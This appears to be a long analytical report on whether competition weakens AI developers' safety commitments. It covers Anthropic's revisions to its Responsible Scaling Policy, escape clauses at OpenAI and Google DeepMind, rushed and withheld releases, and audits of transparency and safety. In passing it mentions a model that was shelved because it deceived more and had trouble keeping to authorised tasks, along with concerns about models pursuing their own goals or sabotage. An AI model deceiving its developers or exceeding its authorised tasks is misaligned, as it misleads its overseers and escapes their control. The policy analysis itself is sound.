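Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they faced the heaviest penalties if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Better audits made detection more likely for every plant, but the penalty was large only for the worst offenders. If AI developers faced honest auditors but no serious penalties, the public might learn more about their models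 without the models becoming much safer.

The closest parallel is an AI developer that chooses and pays its own outside evaluators. Gujarat's results support assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund, but they don't show that changing the source of payment would be enough, because Duflo and colleagues tested the whole package together. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though the researchers did not assign it at random. They also warn that auditors and the engineers who check them might start to collude over a longer period.

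### Why AI may be different

An AI developer gains less from being careful alone than a biologist does, because it is exposed to the hazard its rivals create, while a careful biologist can protect the quality of her own work even if every rival rushes. But the head of an AI company could be among the victims of its worst mistake. A garage owner breathes only a tiny part of the pollution from the cars he wrongly passes, so developers might take more care than garages do. We can't tell from the field studies which effect is stronger.

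People can also repair much of the damage in these industries. When later teams solved the same proteins again, they recovered about three quarters of the quality that Hill and Stein believe was lost to racing. Repeating a structure typically costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. No one could repair a catastrophe that killed most people or permanently removed human control over AI, and researchers couldn't learn from thousands of examples of it, as they did from defaults and emissions tests.

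All of these studies needed a way to find out the truth. A company eventually defaults or pays its debts, and an engineer in Gujarat could take a second sample from the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks. AI evaluators can repeat a test for a known fault, such as giving dangerous instructions, but they have no equally reliable way to tell whether a model would deceive its developer in a situation nobody has tested.

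## The record of individual developers' promises and release decisions, 2023 to 2026

Economists can compare garages that have many nearby competitors with garages that have few, but nobody can rerun an AI release with fewer rivals. The evidence from AI developers is therefore a record of what each company promised, what it did when keeping the promise became a disadvantage, and what reasons it gave. Anthropic's record is the most complete because the company has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023.

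### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework from any AI company. It described levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (first version, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

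*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes how the exception to Anthropic's promise widened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Rivals with weaker safeguards are common in a competitive industry, so the new exception turned a nearly unilateral commitment into one that depended on what rivals did.

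Anthropic also changed smaller requirements. In 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found four lapses, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed another to provide the safety margin the policy required. Version 2.0 extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated employees. It reasoned that the dangers in question came mainly from users getting past a model's safeguards and from models acting on their own, not from stolen models.

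These may all have been sensible corrections to a new kind of policy. An outsider would have trouble telling, because Anthropic wrote the rules, decided whether it had broken them, and changed them.

### Version 3.0 and the argument from collective action

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own commitments mostly continue existing protections, such as filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations include harder measures, such as security strong enough to keep governments from stealing a model. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

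In return, it promised a public Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it would grade itself. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and a separate trust must approve the report.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that safety is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

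Gan's racing model supports only part of this argument. In the model, restraint by one developer is a poor substitute for a common rule, but it still lowers the risk. A lone pause would make the world less safe only if the careful developer did more good by staying at the front than by slowing down. This could be true if its safety research is much better than its rivals', or if governments listen only to leading companies. The policy contains no estimate of either effect.

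In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons that have less to do with rivals. It said its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high, and stronger models came out before those studies ended. It also said that governments had done less than it hoped, and that the highest level of security might be impossible for any company to reach without government help.

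### Three promises about competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The situations depend on what counts as a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
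| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers the case that is most dangerous in the formal models, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would have no obligation to delay in that case.

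Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is conditional, and the condition is hard to meet because Anthropic would need strong evidence about every such competitor at once. If every developer adopted the same wording, each could wait for evidence about the others, and none would have to go first. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, acknowledges that the appendix signals intentions and that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He also doubts that the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

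Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it was free to pause in situations the appendix does not cover, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so. This gives rivals some information about Anthropic's intentions but doesn't bind the company.

The definition of a highly capable model also changed. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI has roughly doubled the overall rate of progress. The second test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. A developer could therefore depend heavily on AI to improve its AI without triggering the promises in the table.

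### Did the old policy discourage honesty?

Karnofsky's main objection to the old policy was that it distorted Anthropic's judgment. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, perhaps for years, and he saw little public benefit in that. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected the pressure to grow.

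An episode from the same month shows how such pressure could operate. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, the old policy would have required Anthropic to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic had still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it did not simply avoid the subject.

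Karnofsky championed the change and so had a reason to defend it, but his account is more believable because it also reflects badly on his employer. It does not necessarily justify removing the consequences, however, since Anthropic could have kept them and let an outside assessor decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Removing them makes it easier for a developer to admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission then does less to stop the model.

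The record is consistent with the view that developers keep promises when breaking them would lose them more than they would gain. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy carried no fine, so the only penalty for breaking it was lost trust. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, at what it calls reasonable cost, but gave up the promise that might have made it fall behind its competitors. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy.

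### A broken promise or an honest correction

Critics and defenders disagree partly because Anthropic's staff had described the policy in different ways. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the discussion of Karnofsky's post that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the first version, defended it in a 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*. He maintains that he only described where the lines were and never said Anthropic would not move them. Karnofsky had written publicly about escape clauses before he joined Anthropic, and the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy.

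Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from the stronger impression, because people took jobs there or dropped their criticism in the belief that the company would stop if its models became too dangerous. He compares this with an earlier belief, which several people say they got from employees, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capability. Anthropic is now one of the leaders. Outsiders have reason to care about this pattern even if nobody meant to mislead them. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what and who had relied on it.

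Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause would have been a much stronger warning than a Risk Report can be. They would have liked more unconditional promises of a modest kind, such as a minimum number of safety staff. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. It could have paused and fallen behind, or used its escape clause and argued that its own models added little danger. They prefer that it admitted the problem and published more about its risks.

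They also note that Anthropic changed its starting point. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind. Both versions depend on what rivals do, but the starting point matters because a developer that lacks good information about its rivals will tend to stay there.

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable, and Mowshowitz thought it better to break the promise openly and early than quietly just before a release. Both still want the company to lose trust for breaking it. If a developer could break a promise without consequences, people would have no reason to believe the next one.

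### Escape clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two largest rivals also made their safety promises depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also revised in 2025, describes some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and says the company's own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others do something similar.

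| Framework | What lets the developer do less | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer | Consult government authorities and, as far as possible, make the case publicly |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival's dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
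| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others failing to adopt similar protections | None specified |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No trigger needed for safeguards that are only recommendations | Explain the decision in a Risk Report |

OpenAI's clause is the most precisely defined. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 10 on some scale and a careless rival releases a similar model with safeguards of 4. OpenAI could lower its own to 5 but not to 4, provided the overall risk did not rise much. This limit prevents developers from repeatedly undercutting one another, but the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards. The requirement to announce the change is valuable because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met it, but OpenAI itself judges whether overall risk has meaningfully risen.

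Without an escape clause, a promise could force a careful developer out of the race and leave only careless ones in it. But developers usually excuse cuts to safety by pointing to a rival with weaker safeguards, and such rivals are also the usual reason to want a binding promise.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Including a number can make a promise look firmer than it is. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years for research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, from interviews with people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had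 repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving 20%.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team might have ended up with only a small share of the company's computing capacity. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in 2023, reserved 20 for the team, and then tripled its total every year. The team would have had 20% of the total in the first year but less than 1% in the fourth. OpenAI also didn't specify how it would measure the share or when the team would get it, and no outsider could inspect the accounts.

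Leike's complaint suggests that products and safety competed for the same scarce chips, as they do in the race models. But the team's leaders had also been involved in a bitter dispute over the company's management, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to remove its chief executive. OpenAI might have treated a less divided team better even if it had faced the same competition.

### Hurried releases and withheld ones

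The best-known report of rushed testing also concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that staff and outside testers had only days to examine new models, whereas some had been given six months for GPT-4. Some testers of o3, a model that reasons before answering, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and care.

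Both accounts could be partly true. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took people weeks, so the length of testing is a poor measure of its quality. But one tester of GPT-4 recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, and a process that lasts a few days can't find such problems. Releasing early could win OpenAI customers and attention before a rival released its next model. OpenAI published no comparison of what the shorter and longer tests had found.

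In 2026 developers more often announced that they were holding models back. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before such abilities became common. It gave up general sales of its best model in the meantime, but kept important customers and got a great deal of publicity. The danger could be real and Anthropic could still have had other reasons to restrict access. It may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone, and restricted access makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by training on its answers.

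OpenAI went further in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters (2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and cited a report that it deceived more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI lost several weeks of sales at the top of its range before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The case shows that OpenAI will sometimes withhold a finished model in a close race. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would withhold a model that customers wanted, because business customers also dislike an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and a company that cared only about revenue might have done the same.

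On 30 November Amodei announced several kinds of restraint, which some news reports conflated. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Separately, it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for the next generation of models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that pretraining moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that no specific incident had prompted the change.

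It is hard to estimate how much the six-week delay set Anthropic back. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". In Gan's model, a six-week lag behind two equal rivals would lower a developer's chance of winning from 33% to about 31%, a small drop unless the delays continue. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, but it was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, which could slow it more than the six-week delay.

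Investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have thought that caution would protect the company from an accident or harsh regulation. But rumours that Anthropic had found a new way to break encryption had spread over the same weekend, so the rise does not measure what investors thought of the delay. Amodei had other reasons to announce the delay then. Safety researchers were criticising the company, voters had just shown their distrust of AI, and he was asking Congress for rules that would slow his rivals too.

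We can't estimate from these cases how often competition leads developers to cut corners, because companies usually announce when they hold a model back, while the public learns of a rushed test only if someone talks to a journalist. Suppose companies hurried 20 releases and delayed 20 for safety, announced half of the delays, and had a tenth of the hurried releases leak. The public would know of ten delays and two hurried releases. Developers seemed to shift from haste in 2025 to restraint in 2026, but this could be because they became more careful, their models became more dangerous, or they had more to gain from being seen as careful. We also don't know what these companies would have done without rivals.

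### A buyer who wanted fewer limits

In early 2026 Anthropic came under pressure from a customer, the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and, when Anthropic would not give way, designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The dispute peaked in the same week as version 3.0, probably by coincidence, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for about a year. In version 3.0, Anthropic gave up a promise about what it would do in the future, whereas in the dispute it kept a limit that was already in force, despite considerable harm to itself. Mowshowitz sees more hope in stands that a company takes now than in those it says it will take later. The theory of commitment problems offers a reason for this, which is that a company taking a stand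 today has already accepted the consequences, while a company that only promises one can still reconsider.

Rivals' decisions affected how much pressure the Pentagon could apply. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to any lawful use of its models. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement also permitted all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance, as well as using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or official policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. Its written limits resembled Anthropic's, but the limit on weapons depended on rules that the government could change.

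The Pentagon could therefore turn to another developer, just as New York drivers could take their cars to a more lenient garage. Competition mattered even though no rival had asked Anthropic to change anything. But Anthropic gained some customers from the dispute, and its app briefly became the most downloaded free app on American iPhones.

Courts have since reached different conclusions about this designation and a parallel one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a federal court in California found in August that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This puts developers in a difficult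 position, because they need that ability to enforce limits on how their models are used.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei accepts that competition can push safety down but believes that a careful company can use it to push safety up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how this works through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

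Safety frameworks are the best evidence for Amodei's claim. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published one five months after OpenAI. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have them. Anthropic says some companies also adopted filters similar to its own to block help with biological weapons. The order of events fits Amodei's claim but doesn't prove it, because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had promoted such frameworks to the whole industry, and governments were also asking companies for them. Amodei doesn't name the recruits or the practices, so nobody can check how much hiring contributed.

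The practices that spread were mostly ones a company could adopt without falling behind. The framework is a document, and the filters affect a narrow range of requests. No rival is known to have answered Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause with an unconditional one of its own, and Anthropic eventually withdrew its promise. Escape clauses also spread. OpenAI added one six months after Anthropic widened its own, but it may not have copied Anthropic, since METR had suggested such language from the start. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will now use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing Risk Reports in return.

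Anthropic's latest actions are a harder test of the race to the top. It has given outside evaluators from METR and other organisations access similar to an employee's, and it will try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to help train the next. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails. But supporting a rule that would bind everyone demands much less of a developer than delaying its own model, so the evidence for a race to the top would be stronger if a rival also delayed a training run.

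Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Since an extra developer also adds danger in Gan's model, a careful newcomer makes the race safer only if it improves its rivals' practices enough to outweigh the competition it adds. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record shows it has done so, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

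Many people in the field reject his conclusion. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement's organisers accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the dropped commitment to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

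The statement is right about the commitment, and Amodei's own essay confirms that Anthropic continues to develop frontier models that he considers risky. The number of signatures is less informative, because the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster and can't all have meant the same thing. The statement also doesn't compare Anthropic with other developers. A company can be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe, so the statement is consistent with the claim that Anthropic is more careful than others, but it gives a reason not to be reassured by that claim.

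Twelve days later Anthropic announced its delays. The statement may have affected the timing or tone of the announcement, but the company had been moving staff to safety work for months. Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". He did not say what test result would convince the company of this, or name an outsider who could decide that it was time to stop.

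## Audits of many companies, and surveys of people in the field

A few well-documented episodes at Anthropic and OpenAI may not represent the industry. Auditors ask the same questions about many companies and publish the answers for all of them, which makes it harder to pick only the examples that support a conclusion.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, to guard the models against theft, and to tell the public what the models could do. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and assigned nobody to check whether the companies kept them.

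*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Three of them covered the promise about theft, asking whether a company protects its model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model) against hackers, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the question asked. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and many of the disagreements arose because the promises were vague.

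The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did much better on some promises than on others.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Join a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Test models for every danger on the White House's list | 2 |
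| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Of the eight full commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who find flaws (34%). They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images (92%), but companies that made no such models got full marks automatically. The eight companies that made them averaged 84%.

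Every company kept its promise to report what its models can do, but these reports are also good advertising. Companies would probably have published them anyway, so a high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that future agreements require companies to report what they did differently because of the agreement.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which included a promise to publish safety frameworks. Four more signed later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 signatories have published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung published narrower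 documents.

The total may have changed since METR made this list, but probably not by much, because it matches Williams and Freund's count from 2026. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, was still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to publish full frameworks. A weak framework also adds as much to the count as a strong one, and the count doesn't fall when a company loosens its framework, as Anthropic did.

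### Falling scores

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conducted the most detailed audit of openness, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They used 100 yes-or-no questions to score 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models, including their training data, their risks and who uses them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

Much of that fall may come from changes in the index's questions and companies rather than from greater secrecy. Only nine questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Four companies with low scores also entered the index for the first time, and without them the 2025 average would have been 49.

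Even so, seven of the nine companies that the index covered in both years lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18, and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. Some companies stopped disclosing certain information. OpenAI no longer named the supplier of its computing power, and Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report.

The AI Safety Index covers conduct more broadly, with 37 indicators ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on these indicators up to June 2026. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.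 Of the eight companies also in the previous edition, four did worse and only Meta did better.

Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies got an F. Reviewers also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

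The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind support the option of a pause only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stop at the same time, on terms everyone can verify. None has promised to pause first. A company could take this position even if it expected those conditions never to be met.

### What the scores measure

A company can do well in one audit and badly in another.

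| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework promised in Seoul | Transparency Index 2025 | AI Safety Index 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | 35 | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Published | 41 | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | 31 | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | Narrower document | 95 | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | 14 | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | 18 | F |

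IBM has the highest score ever on the Transparency Index but has not published the kind of framework it promised in Seoul. A company can be very open about its training data and costs without saying what it would do about a dangerous model.

These audits mostly measure disclosure, which is a poor guide to safety when companies have reasons not to disclose. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made promises to the White House had published no evidence of how they protected their model weights. In the 2025 Transparency Index, which covers a somewhat different group, eight of 13 companies described their protections, in some cases because the researchers had asked. Some of these companies may have had the protections before they described them.

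A high score can also mislead, because auditors usually have to trust what a company tells them. The Future of Life Institute calls this a significant limitation of its own index. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

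Taking part in an audit also raises a company's score. In the Transparency Index, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose information the researchers had to find averaged 25. The first group could reveal things no outsider would have found, but it also did somewhat better on six questions about material that would have been public anyway (4.6 points compared with 3.5), so its members may be more open in general. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before.

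The AI Safety Index has the same problem. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, and they took the top five places. Answering is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If reviewers gave all ten equal weight, a company could gain about 0.07 grade points overall just by answering. Z.ai, which answered, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The effect is far too small to explain the 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but answering may also have given reviewers favourable evidence about other indicators.

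Some raters also campaign on the issues they grade. The Future of Life Institute wants governments to restrain the development of superintelligence, and one of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit that development until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. Someone who thought a prohibition unwise would not count a refusal to endorse it as a safety failing. With equal weights, this indicator too could change a company's overall result by only about 0.07 points.

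The choice of reviewers could matter more. The panel includes respected computer scientists and governance researchers, but also the head of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Several members have warned publicly about catastrophic risks, and people who consider those risks remote might grade existential safety less harshly. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. METR had promoted safety frameworks before it began counting them, but a count of published documents depends little on opinion.

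### Whether rivalry explains the differences

None of these audits tests whether a company's score depends on its competitive position. Some patterns in their results are relevant, but each has several possible explanations.

Companies at or near the front of the race often score better on safety promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, averaged 74% on the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The top three companies in the AI Safety Index are also among the leaders in capability. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which strong teams have room to be careful while weak ones take more risks. But the leaders also have more money and staff to write policies, and the commitments suited them better. For example, a company that trains no large models has little reason to build elaborate protections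 for model weights.

In the Transparency Index, by contrast, the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, do not sell the most capable models and mainly serve other businesses. The four companies that mainly serve businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that focus on consumers averaged 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know about a model's data and risks because they take on some of those risks themselves. If so, competition for these customers rewards openness, much as competing travel agencies in Tsoy's model gain from having fewer chatbot accidents. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39, so the business model doesn't fully explain the scores.

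The reasons companies give for withholding information are more direct evidence that rivals matter. On 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages. Google said that publishing how much computing power it used in training could show competitors its approach. These reasons are plausible, but they could also be a convenient way to avoid giving others, such as fear of a copyright lawsuit over training data.

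Commercial incentives may also affect which test results companies publish. In the Transparency Index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time. Good capability results attract customers, while results about risks may help someone who later sues the company.

A better test would be to track each company's score over time and see whether it falls when a rival catches up. The existing indexes have too little data for this. The AI Safety Index has had four editions, each covering at most nine companies, for a total of fewer than 36 overall grades. Its questions also often change between editions. An audit that measured disclosure could also miss a company that quietly cut a week of testing in response to a rival.

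### What staff told a reporter

People who work on these models might notice such a cut, but none of these audits surveyed researchers or employees about racing, pressure to release models, or trust in company promises. The Future of Life Institute sent its questionnaire to companies, so the answers are official.

In the press report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew the models' risks first-hand feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks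 were.

This testimony can't show how common these views are. If the two companies employed 8,000 people between them, twenty-five sources would be about 0.3% of the staff, and a reporter could find that many worried employees whether 5% or 95% of their colleagues agreed with them. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. A survey would need a random sample, real anonymity and a published response rate to show how common the views are.

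Even if these informed sources aren't typical, they can still be right about what they have seen. Their accounts are good evidence that staff were debating whether to release or even train stronger models, and that the companies had found some models hard to control in tests. Anonymous critics were not the only people concerned. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had said publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Amodei.

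The fear that executives will choose profits is weaker evidence about competition, because it is a prediction about decisions they had not yet made and because a company without rivals could also put profits first. In reply, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and cited its delay in pretraining.

One option under discussion was for companies to keep their strongest models internal. A developer would give up sales but could still use the models to speed up its own research. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Keeping models internal could also make restraint between rivals harder, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because rivals can't respond to hidden progress.

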